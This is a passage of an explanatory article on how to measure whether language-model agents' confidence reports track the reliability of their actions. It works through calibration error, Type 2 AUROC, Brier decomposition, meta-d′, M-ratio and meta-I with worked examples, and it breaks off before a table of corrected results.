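# Measuring whether language model confidence reports track the reliability of their actions

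## What would it mean for an agent's confidence to track its reliability?

A language model agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or making purchases. It can also report how confident it is that an action will work, and researchers have begun to measure how far those reports can be trusted. Their methods come mostly from psychology and weather forecasting, where researchers were assessing people's confidence in their own judgments long before language models existed.

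Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug. It edits two files, runs the project's tests, and submits a patch, stating that it is 90% confident the patch is correct. The developer can merge the patch unread or spend half an hour checking it. She can't decide from this one confidence report, because a patch given 90% confidence could be good or bad. She needs a record of many earlier patches, the confidence attached to each, and how each turned out. She could look for two different things in that record, and they are easy to confuse.

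### Actions, outcomes and reports

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. An action is one thing the model produces for the harness to carry out, such as a command or an edit. An observation is what comes back. The whole sequence is the trajectory, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T): a starting state, then actions and observations in turn up to step T. The outcome Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Somebody has to choose what success means. For the patch it could be passing a set of hidden tests, or surviving review, or breaking nothing for a month, and a report that does well against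 one of these standards may do badly against another.

A confidence report is any number that people take as the model's estimate of how likely an answer, action or task is to succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) looks for one such number for a coding agent's entire trajectory. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes an integer from 0 to 100 beside every action to predict whether the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Predicting whether each step is correct would be a poor target, because long tasks usually allow many routes and "the right next step" often has no clear meaning.

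Verbal confidence is a number that the model writes out. Token-probability confidence can be measured without asking the model anything, because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) records the logarithms of these probabilities for every action in a trajectory. A researcher can then average them, take the lowest, or train a small predictor on them.

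These probabilities are a slightly inexact measure of confidence, though, because they apply to a particular wording rather than to the answer it expresses. As Lin and colleagues point out, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and the model has to divide its probability among them. Longer outputs also tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, whether or not they are right. So the two kinds of report can disagree about the same action.

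### Two agents, ten actions each

Suppose Agent A and Agent B each take ten actions and succeed on eight. Agent A reports 80% every time. Agent B reports 90% on its eight successes and 70% on its two failures.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all the actions it reports with confidence p, a fraction p succeed. But its reports don't help the developer choose which patches to read, because it gives good and bad patches the same confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

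She would rather have Agent B, even though it is badly calibrated. If she merges everything B submits with 90% confidence and reads everything it submits with 70%, she catches both failures and wastes no time on the rest. B has metacognitive sensitivity, which means its confidence separates its successes from its failures. Machine learning papers usually call this discrimination.

The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard recipe. Sort the n reports into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of successes there, and average the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of reports nₘ that it holds:

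ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |success rateₘ − average confidenceₘ|

All of Agent A's reports fall in one bin, where its average confidence equals its success rate, so its ECE is 0. Agent B's ECE is 0.8 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.7| = 0.22. The same agent can get a different ECE if the bins change. If all of B's reports go into one bin from 50% to 100%, its average confidence is 86% and its success rate is 80%, so its ECE drops to 0.06.

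Sensitivity calls for a measure that looks only at the order of the reports. The Type 2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half:

Type 2 AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ is the confidence on a success and c⁻ the confidence on a failure. Eight successes and two failures make sixteen pairs. For Agent A all sixteen are ties, which gives 0.5, the value of a coin flip. For Agent B the success wins every time, which gives 1. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) presents the measure as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction, back the one with the higher confidence, and the AUROC is how often you win. "Type 2" is a psychologists' label. The Type 1 task is the decision itself, and the Type 2 task is the judgment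 of whether that decision was right. (Signal detection theory has a further measure, meta-d′, which takes account of performance on the Type 1 task.)

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, mixes calibration and sensitivity in one number. It is the average squared distance between each report cᵢ and its outcome yᵢ, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

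Agent A scores 0.16 and Agent B 0.106, so B wins here in spite of its ECE. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into parts that show why. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets them out as follows, with ȳ for the overall success rate, and with nₖ and ȳₖ for the number of actions at confidence value cₖ and their success rate:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

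- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) (ȳₖ − cₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) (ȳₖ − ȳ)²
- uncertainty = ȳ (1 − ȳ)

The term "reliability" is misleading here, because in this formula it is a penalty and its best value is zero. Resolution improves the score, and it grows as the success rates at different confidence values move further apart. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed, so confidence reports cannot change it.

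| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Reliability (penalty) | 0 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Resolution (credit) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

### Why a rescaling repairs B and not A

The last column comes from reading B's 90% as 100% and its 70% as 0%. Siegert proves that the reliability term equals the improvement in score from replacing each reported value with the success rate observed at that value. For Agent B that improvement is 0.106, its entire score. The same procedure leaves Agent A's 80% unchanged. No other rule based only on the reported number would do better, because it would have to change all ten of A's identical reports in the same way. Improving A's score requires new information, from a different signal or a different agent. Zhu and Ebert, writing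 about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

Temperature scaling, the one-parameter method that Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, would not repair B. With two possible outcomes, it divides the log-odds by a constant, which can never move 70% below 50%. Platt scaling, an older method, can repair B because it adds a shift as a second parameter. Someone must fit either method to past cases and assume that future cases will resemble them, and two failures are far too few to establish that 70% means certain failure.

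Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats ranking as less useful for deployment because AUROC does not measure whether confidence values match success rates. Yona and colleagues recommend prioritising ranking. The two-agent example supports their view if the developer has a record from which to learn the rescaling. Without one, she has to take the numbers at face value, and if she had decided in advance to merge everything above 60%, she would merge both of B's failures.

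Real reports fall between A and B, where using confidence to filter out errors can also remove many correct answers. In the published results on factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, that share was still about 28%.

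### From human judges to language models

Psychologists were collecting confidence ratings by the 1880s, when Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow used them in experiments on small differences in sensation. A generation later, Henmon found that confidence and accuracy were positively correlated on the whole, but that confidence was "not a reliable index of accuracy". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote him and add that more recent research largely supports his finding. John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later described it as a loop of monitoring and control, as when a student notices which chapter she has not learned and spends the evening studying it.

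Fleming and Lau were concerned that popular correlation measures do not separate sensitivity from bias, a general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. They give the example of a person, much like Agent B, who is 90% confident in her right answers and 80% confident in her wrong ones but is right only 60% of the time.

The usual starting point for language models is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, which answered questions and wrote short programs but did not act as agents. In one method, the researchers put a model's own proposed answer into a new prompt, with "True" and "False" as options, and used the probability of the "True" token as the confidence report. Without worked examples in the prompt, these reports were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding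 examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, which is roughly the effect of rescaling Agent B's reports.

The other method trained the model to predict from the question alone, without a proposed answer, whether it would answer correctly. The team called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It also changed with context, although training had used only bare questions. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, P(IK) was 18% without context and 78% with the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt.

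The same trivia-trained predictor performed unevenly on other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on Python functions, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on Lambada, a test of supplying a passage's last word. On Lambada it gave consistently low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give. On arithmetic it ranked the questions well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. When the team added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, the arithmetic AUROC rose only from 0.928 to 0.987, while the Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.042.

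Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for anyone. To check, they compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average confidence was higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right, but only by five to seven percentage points.

Among the 120 papers that Lin and colleagues collected, work on agents is nearly absent before 2024 and grows quickly through 2025 and into 2026. The developer with the unread patch would want this work to answer three questions. The first is whether an agent's confidence separates its good actions from its bad ones when the actions are edits or purchases rather than trivia answers. The second is whether that separation survives a change of conditions, which the fall from 0.864 on trivia to 0.606 on Lambada gives some reason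 to doubt. The third is whether, if the separation does survive, confidence may be used to decide what the agent does without anyone reading the patch.

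## How does signal detection theory measure metacognitive sensitivity?

A Type 2 AUROC depends on the task as well as on how well someone judges their own answers. The trivia-trained predictor that Kadavath and colleagues built had a much higher AUROC on arithmetic than on mathematical word problems, but this may not mean that the model had better insight into its arithmetic. Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on people, and their solution comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical model of how an observer makes decisions from noisy evidence.

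### Two distributions and a criterion

*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) reanalyses a typical experiment. Participants saw a blurry striped patch for a tenth of a second, then reported whether it leaned left or right and how confident they were. The effect of the same patch on a person varies from trial to trial because both the image and the nervous system are noisy. Signal detection theory treats the effect on each trial as a single number x, the evidence, which is high when the patch seems to lean right and low when it seems to lean left.

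Over many trials, the evidence values from right-leaning patches form one bell curve and those from left-leaning patches form another. In the simplest version, both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their centres, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the person can tell the two kinds of patch apart. The right-leaning curve is centred at +d′/2 and the left-leaning curve at −d′/2. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and she can only guess.

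She still has to turn x into an answer. The model assumes that she answers "right" whenever x exceeds some criterion c, and "left" otherwise. A hit is a "right" answer to a right-leaning patch, and a false alarm is a "right" answer to a left-leaning one. An experimenter can count both, and the two rates are enough to recover the hidden quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

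The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If she has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, their z values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0, midway between the curves. If she then becomes reluctant to say "right" and moves her criterion to 0.5, her hits fall to 69%, her false alarms to 7% and her overall accuracy from 84% to 81%, but d′ is still 2. The theory is attractive mainly because it separates how much a person can see from which answer she prefers to give. Plotting hits against false alarms for every possible criterion gives the ordinary, or Type 1, ROC curve.

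### Confidence as distance from the criterion

If x falls just above the criterion c, the patch could easily have leaned left, but this is unlikely if x falls far above c. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, therefore assume that the observer sets an additional criterion on each side of c and reports high confidence when x lies beyond it. A confidence scale with more levels needs more of these criteria.

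High confidence in a correct answer is a Type 2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong one is a Type 2 false alarm. Their rates follow from areas under the two bell curves. For "right" answers, with the confidence criterion at c₂ and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

Type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(c₂ − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

Type 2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(c₂ + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

The denominators are the shares of right-leaning and left-leaning patches that she calls "right", and the numerators are the shares that she calls "right" with high confidence. Moving c₂ while d′ and c stay fixed traces out the Type 2 ROC curve. With real ratings on a four-point scale, for example, a researcher can divide low from high confidence in three places, and each division gives one point on the curve. The area under the curve is the Type 2 AUROC.

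Some psychologists put the Type 2 rates into the ordinary formula for d′ and called the result "Type 2 d′". That formula assumes two normal curves of equal width, but the evidence behind wrong answers follows only the tail of a normal curve, cut off at the criterion. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore worked this out in 2003, as Fleming and Lau recount. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, then calculated how much Type 2 d′ depends on the criteria. For an observer with a d′ of 1 who uses all her evidence, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.95 as only her criteria moved, within ranges that an experimenter might plausibly meet. With extreme criteria it could be negative.

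### Two ideal observers with different scores

The Type 2 AUROC does not assume normal curves for right and wrong answers, so it avoids that mistake. It has a different weakness, which we can show with two imaginary observers. Ruth has a d′ of 2 and Sam has a d′ of 1. Both place their criterion at 0 and report high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit from it. Both also base their confidence on exactly the evidence they used to answer, so neither could judge their own answers any better with the evidence they have.

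For Ruth, the formulas give a Type 2 hit rate of 0.500/0.841, or 59%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.023/0.159, or 14%. Sam's rates are 0.309/0.691, or 45%, and 0.067/0.309, or 22%. Sam gives high confidence to a smaller share of his correct answers than Ruth does, and to a larger share of his wrong ones. With two levels of confidence and ties counting as half, the Type 2 AUROC is 0.73 for Ruth and 0.61 for Sam.

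The same distance from the criterion implies different accuracy for the two observers. At 1 unit, Ruth has an 88% chance of being right and Sam only 73%. But the gap in their scores doesn't depend on choosing a cut. If both report their exact distance, their AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.66. Sam's is lower entirely because his eyesight is poorer. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of an observer with a d′ of 0. All her correct answers are lucky guesses, so no amount of self-knowledge could help her tell them from her errors.

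The Type 1 criterion also matters. Barrett and colleagues found that the area under the Type 2 curve can, perversely, be greatest when the observer gives the same answer on almost every trial. If Ruth always answers "right", she is correct exactly when the patch leans right. Her confidence ratings then separate correct answers from errors if they separate right-leaning patches from left-leaning ones, and she can base them on the full width of both evidence curves. Her AUROC can rise from 0.80 to 0.92 while her accuracy drops to 50%.

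A two-level AUROC also depends on how freely a person says "high", because a two-level rating supplies only one point on the Type 2 ROC curve. Psychologists often describe the Type 2 AUROC as unaffected by this, and *The future of metacognition research* (2024) repeats the point, which holds for the complete curve. If Ruth reserves "high" for evidence more than 2 units from her criterion, only 19% of her correct answers and 1% of her wrong ones are rated "high", and her two-level AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.59 even though her evidence is unchanged.

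A difference between two AUROCs can reflect the task, the answering strategy or the rating scale, as well as self-knowledge. Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that almost all studies of language models' metacognitive sensitivity use measures with this limitation.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

A third observer, Tom, has a d′ of 2 and an accuracy of 84%, like Ruth. But his confidence ratings resemble Sam's, with high ratings on 45% of his correct answers and 22% of his wrong ones. Given his d′, his ratings should distinguish his correct answers from his wrong ones better than they do.

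Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a way to say how much better. Ignore Tom's actual accuracy for a moment and look only at his ratings. What d′ would an ideal observer need in order to produce them? Sam is that ideal observer, so the answer is 1. This is Tom's meta-d′. Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, one can divide them:

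M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

For Tom this is 1/2, or 0.5. Ruth and Sam both have an M-ratio of 1.

| | Ruth | Sam | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| High confidence when correct | 59% | 45% | 45% |
| High confidence when wrong | 14% | 22% | 22% |
| Type 2 AUROC, two levels | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Meta-d′ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Fleming and Lau say the M-ratio measures metacognitive efficiency, as distinct from metacognitive sensitivity. They interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost in making the confidence rating.

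Sam's and Tom's ratings are equally informative as measured by meta-d′, but Sam has the higher M-ratio. Maniscalco and Lau call the first measure absolute sensitivity and the second relative sensitivity, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding which of Tom's answers to check needs absolute sensitivity, and Sam's greater efficiency doesn't affect that decision. The M-ratio helps answer whether Tom's confidence ratings could become more informative without any improvement in his eyesight.

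In practice the fit uses counts. For each combination of stimulus s and answer r, a researcher counts how often the person gave each confidence rating y. A computer then searches for the meta-d′ and the confidence criteria, together written θ, that make those counts most probable, by maximising

log L(θ) = Σ n(y, s, r) × log P_θ(y | s, r)

where n is the observed count and P_θ is the probability of rating y under the model. The confidence criteria have to stay in order, so that higher ratings lie further from the Type 1 criterion. That criterion must also stay in the same relative position, which Maniscalco and Lau define as c/d′. If a person has a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1, then an imagined observer with a d′ of 1 has to have a criterion of 1/3. Otherwise the ideal observer would differ from the real one in her preference for one answer as well as in her evidence.

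The fit treats "left" and "right" answers separately, because pooling them can make informative confidence ratings look less informative. Suppose Ruth sets her confidence criteria at −1.5 and 0.76 instead of −1 and 1. Her overall Type 2 false-alarm rate stays at 14%, but her hit rate drops from 59% to 54%. Her confidence is just as informative within each kind of answer, and meta-d′ is still 2. Maniscalco and Lau acknowledge that one could count the poor coordination between the two criteria as a failure of metacognition, in which case an approach like Galvin and colleagues' would be preferable.

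Maniscalco and Lau also tested the method on a simulated observer that answered from evidence with a d′ of 2, but rated its confidence from a copy of that evidence with added noise of standard deviation 1. Over ten million trials, the fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, so the ratings were about as good as those of an ideal observer with half the d′. A low meta-d′ does not establish that noise is the cause, because a person whose confidence criteria vary from trial to trial would also have one. Maniscalco and Lau describe the measure as "descriptive but not explanatory".

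Barrett and colleagues simulated people who each did 50 trials and found that meta-d′ varied more than d′ did and was biased, upward or downward depending on which extreme cases they excluded. With 300 trials, the bias was roughly zero in the case they tried. Meta-d′ also becomes unstable when any of the underlying rates is below 5% or above 95%, because the normal curve is so flat there that a few trials can shift the estimate a long way. For small samples, researchers can use *HMeta-d* (2017), which estimates meta-d′ for a whole group together, so that each person's estimate also draws on the others' data.

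### When the M-ratio is above 1

If confidence used only the evidence behind the answer, the M-ratio could fall below 1 but would exceed it only by chance. People's M-ratios do sometimes exceed 1, partly because evidence can keep arriving after the answer. A person who has to respond quickly may realise a moment later that she pressed the wrong button. In the simple model, she could never rate her own answer as less than 50% likely to be right, because she would have chosen the other one. When Barrett and colleagues modelled an observer whose evidence improves between the answer and the rating, meta-d′ was greater than d′, as expected.

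Dayan's version divides one person into an "actor", who gives the answer, and a "rater", who gives the confidence. The rater gets a noisy copy of the actor's evidence and some private evidence about the stimulus. The M-ratio was 1.7 when the actor's d′ was 1 and the noise in the private evidence had a standard deviation of 5. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.5 raised the M-ratio to 4.5.

A value above 1 can also appear when nobody has gained any evidence. Dayan discusses an extreme case from Rahnev and Fleming, in which an observer sees some patches perfectly and guesses blindly at the rest. To match Ruth's accuracy of 84%, this observer must see 68% of the patches and guess correctly on half of the other 32%. If she reports high confidence exactly when she saw the patch, then 81% of her correct answers get high confidence and none of her wrong ones do, which gives a Type 2 AUROC of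 0.91. She is only reporting which patches were easy, and the model of two bell curves does not describe her. Anyone who worked out a d′ of 2 from her accuracy and compared her with Ruth would therefore wrongly credit her with remarkable insight.

Milder mixtures have a similar effect. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns that pooling several difficulty levels can inflate estimates of metacognition, and recommends using a single level where possible. He also advises against assuming that a ratio above 1 means evidence was gained or a ratio below 1 means it was lost. So Fleming and Lau's interpretation of 0.7 as a 30% loss is justified only if the model's other assumptions are correct.

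### The assumptions and their critics

The two bell curves may not have the same width. In a detection task, where people say whether they saw anything, evidence may vary more when a stimulus is present than when it is absent. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data from a model with unequal widths and found that a model with equal widths, but different metacognitive ability for "present" and "absent" answers, fitted the data well. The unequal-width model also fitted data simulated from the equal-width model well. We therefore can't tell from confidence ratings alone whether a person judges her "absent" answers badly or her evidence varies more when a stimulus is present.

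For this reason Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, the web page that distributes the fitting code, recommends assuming equal widths unless the experiment measures them without using confidence, for example by changing the rewards for each answer and measuring how hits and false alarms change. An earlier version of the code estimated unequal widths from the confidence ratings, but he no longer considers that good practice.

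A more damaging criticism is that the M-ratio does not fully do what it was designed to do. Dividing by d′ should remove the effect of task difficulty, and the fitted criteria should account for any general tendency to give high or low ratings. Both corrections work perfectly for simulated observers who follow the model. To test them on people, Rahnev compared 17 measures on six large datasets from two-choice visual tasks. He calculated how much each measure changed between hard and easy stimuli, and how much it changed when he recoded the same people's ratings to make them look more or less confident. The table gives his average effect sizes as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The ideal value is 0.

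| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Task difficulty has a very large effect on the Type 2 AUROC, and dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes most of it. The division slightly overcorrects, so the same people look a little less efficient on easier stimuli. Subtracting d′ overcorrects more, and Rahnev advises against it. The AUROC has a reputation for being free of confidence bias, so its 0.51 may look odd. Ruth's fall from 0.73 to 0.59 suggests a partial explanation, since these ratings had only a few levels.

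The last two rows come from explicit models of how confidence judgments go wrong. Meta-noise is random variation in a person's confidence criteria, and meta-uncertainty is how unsure they are about the quality of their own evidence. Meta-uncertainty seems the least affected by difficulty, but it was also by far the least precise of the 17 measures, and a noisy measure will show small effects of any variable. Rahnev concludes that no measure is clearly better than the M-ratio and keeps it as the default. He suggests checking important results with meta-noise, because confidence bias shifts the two measures in opposite directions.

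He found no significant effect of bias towards one answer on any measure, but this is weak evidence because the only suitable experiment had ten participants.

The M-ratio was also a poor way to compare individuals. When 70 people did the same task on six different days, the agreement between their M-ratios across days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect, even with 400 trials a day. With 50 trials it was 0.16. Estimates from odd and even trials within a session agreed well once there were at least 100 trials, so noise in the calculation can't fully explain the disagreement between days. The M-ratio is also unstable when d′ is close to 0, because calculating it requires dividing by d′. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or roughly 69% accuracy, and at least 100 trials per person.

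### Measuring confidence in bits

Dayan's alternative does without the bell curves. It starts from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Before seeing a confidence report, one is unsure whether the answer is right, and the report may reduce that uncertainty. Meta-I is the average reduction. With r for whether the answer is right and c now standing for the confidence report rather than the criterion:

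meta-I = H(r) − H(r | c)

H(r | c) = Σ_c P(c) × h[P(right | c)]

h[p] = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(r) is h applied to overall accuracy. It is 1 bit when a person is right half the time and 0 when she is always right or always wrong. H(r | c) is the uncertainty that remains once the report is known, averaged over the reports.

One of Dayan's examples is a participant who was right on 855 of 998 trials. That leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about any one answer. Dayan divided the ratings into high and low at the most informative point. Of 420 high-confidence answers 415 were right, which leaves 0.093 bits, and of 578 low-confidence answers 440 were right, which leaves 0.793. So:

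meta-I = 0.593 − (420/998) × 0.093 − (578/998) × 0.793 ≈ 0.094 bits

This person's confidence, cut in two, resolved about a sixth of the uncertainty over whether an answer was right.

Meta-I measures sensitivity, so it still depends on the task. It is 0.085 bits for Ruth and 0.036 bits for Sam, who each use two levels of confidence. It does not keep rising as the task gets easier, because a person who is almost always right leaves little uncertainty to remove. Dayan therefore offers two ways to normalise it. Meta-I1r divides meta-I by its value for an ideal observer with the same d′, which makes it similar to the M-ratio but again assumes bell curves. Meta-I2r divides meta-I by H(r) to give the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes, and it needs no model.

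Meta-I1r and meta-I2r can give very different impressions. In Dayan's simulation with the weak private signal, the M-ratio of 1.7 and meta-I1r of 2 both suggest superb metacognition. However, meta-I2r was 0.12, so 88% of the uncertainty about the answers remained. The rater was better than the actor, but the actor was poor. With the strong private signal, meta-I2r was 0.7.

Dayan also criticizes the M-ratio for giving no credit for finer confidence ratings. Meta-I is higher for a person who can reliably distinguish answers with an 82% chance of being correct from those with an 87% chance than for someone who gives them all the same rating. In the striped-patch data, meta-I kept rising as Dayan allowed more rating levels, but it levelled off far short of the roughly 500 levels the scale permitted. With many levels and few trials, some ratings will coincide with correct answers by chance, which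 inflates meta-I. Dayan estimates the size of this error by shuffling the data.

Meta-I also does not depend on what the confidence labels mean. If a person mistakenly swapped "high" and "low" throughout, her meta-I would not change, but her Type 2 AUROC would drop below 0.5. Meta-I measures how much someone with a record of past reports could learn from the next one. It does not measure whether that report can be taken at face value.

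Meta-I requires only outcomes and reports, so it also applies to Agents A and B, which took ten actions each. It is 0 bits for Agent A, whose reports never varied, and 0.72 bits for Agent B, which equals the total uncertainty in that agent's outcomes. Neither agent has an M-ratio, because editing a file is not a choice between two stimuli, so there is no d′ to divide by.

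## What has to change to apply these measures to an agent's actions?

In the striped-patch experiment, one trial is one patch, one answer and one confidence rating, and the experimenter knows which way the patch leaned. A coding agent may take forty actions before anyone can tell whether its code change works. Before computing any of the measures, a researcher has to decide what counts as a trial and as a success, and those choices can change the result.

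### A single action, a step or a whole task

The closest match to judging a striped patch is a single action with its own right answer, such as a purchase, where the item either matches the order or doesn't. Steps inside a longer task are harder to mark. Lin and colleagues managed it in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to find and move objects, because the simulator, unlike most real tasks, includes a planner that can work out the remaining steps to the goal. They counted a step as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. This label was so lenient that 96% of one model's steps passed, which left few failures to study.

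A researcher can instead label every step a success or a failure according to how the whole attempt ends, as Ashutosh Hathidara does in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. This requires only the final outcome, and it suits someone who has to decide partway through an attempt whether to let the agent continue. But long attempts then count for more than short ones, and failed attempts tend to be long. Hathidara's agent succeeded in 20% of its ALFWorld attempts, yet only about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. If it had reported 20% confidence at every step, it would have been perfectly calibrated when each attempt is counted once, but overconfident when each step is counted once.

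*Agentic Confidence Calibration* treats the whole trajectory as the unit of measurement and criticizes the usual practice of looking only at confidence in the final action. The developer with the unread patch needs this kind of measurement because she has to accept or check the patch as a whole. But each attempt supplies only one trial, so the 100 trials that Rahnev recommends as a minimum would take 100 attempts.

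### Where meta-d′ still applies

Some actions are choices between two options. For example, an agent that handles refund requests has to approve or deny each one, and each request is either valid or invalid. Approving a valid request is a hit and approving an invalid one is a false alarm, so a researcher can calculate the agent's d′ and fit meta-d′ to its confidence reports, just as with striped patches.

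Servajean and Servajean used three tasks of this form. Language models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model did 10,000 trials of a task, or 20,000 for the positive-or-negative task, where d′ was above 3 and harder to estimate. Using the M-ratio changed the conclusions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher Type 2 AUROC on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral-Medium-2508 had on the speech-or-writing task because its task was easier, but its M-ratio was lower.

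A model with a higher d′ but a lower M-ratio can still do better at selective prediction, which means answering only when confident. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) gives the M-ratio too much weight when it suggests that such a model would do worse than a less accurate one with a higher M-ratio. For example, Tom has a higher d′ than Sam and an M-ratio of only 0.5, but 92% of his high-confidence answers are right, against 82% of Sam's, and he gives high confidence slightly more often.

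Most of an agent's actions, such as file edits, are not choices between two options. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can still calculate meta-d′ by relabelling each response as "correct" or "incorrect", but they warn that this may violate the measure's assumptions and that some authors refuse to do it.

### The M-ratios that had to go

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) gave four small open models 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The models answered each question at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens), for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the confidence report.

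Cacioli first used M-ratios to measure metacognitive efficiency. The July 2026 version omits them because they could not have measured it. With striped patches, d′ is calculated from the patches and the answers, and the confidence ratings are separate data. An open-ended question doesn't offer a choice between two answers, so a researcher has only whether the answer was right and how confident the model was. To calculate d′ from these, the researcher has to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of patch, and confidence above or below some middle value as the answer. Then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence.

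Suppose that confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres D standard deviations apart. Cutting them in the middle gives a d′ of D. The finer levels of confidence are more cuts through the same two curves, so the ideal observer who would produce them also has a d′ of D. The M-ratio is therefore 1 whether D is 0.2 and confidence is almost worthless or D is 3 and confidence is excellent. It can differ from 1 only if the curves have different widths. In Cacioli's data, the rank correlation between the M-ratios and the ratio of the two widths was 0.95, which fits this explanation well.

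Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with Dayan's meta-I2r, which doesn't require d′ and measures the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. The study also had a grading problem. A program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it often marked an answer wrong when the right name appeared inside a longer sentence. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Some models were wordier than others, so these errors lowered some models' scores much more than others'.

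The repair was to accept any answer that contained an accepted name. This raised the agreement with human markers from 0.76 to 0.86 and removed the headline finding. Before the correction, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence seemed, in perfect reverse order. Mistral had appeared to be the least accurate model with the most informative confidence. Its accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, and its meta-I2r fell from 0.328 to 0.206, the third highest of the four. The corrected results at a temperature of 1 are:

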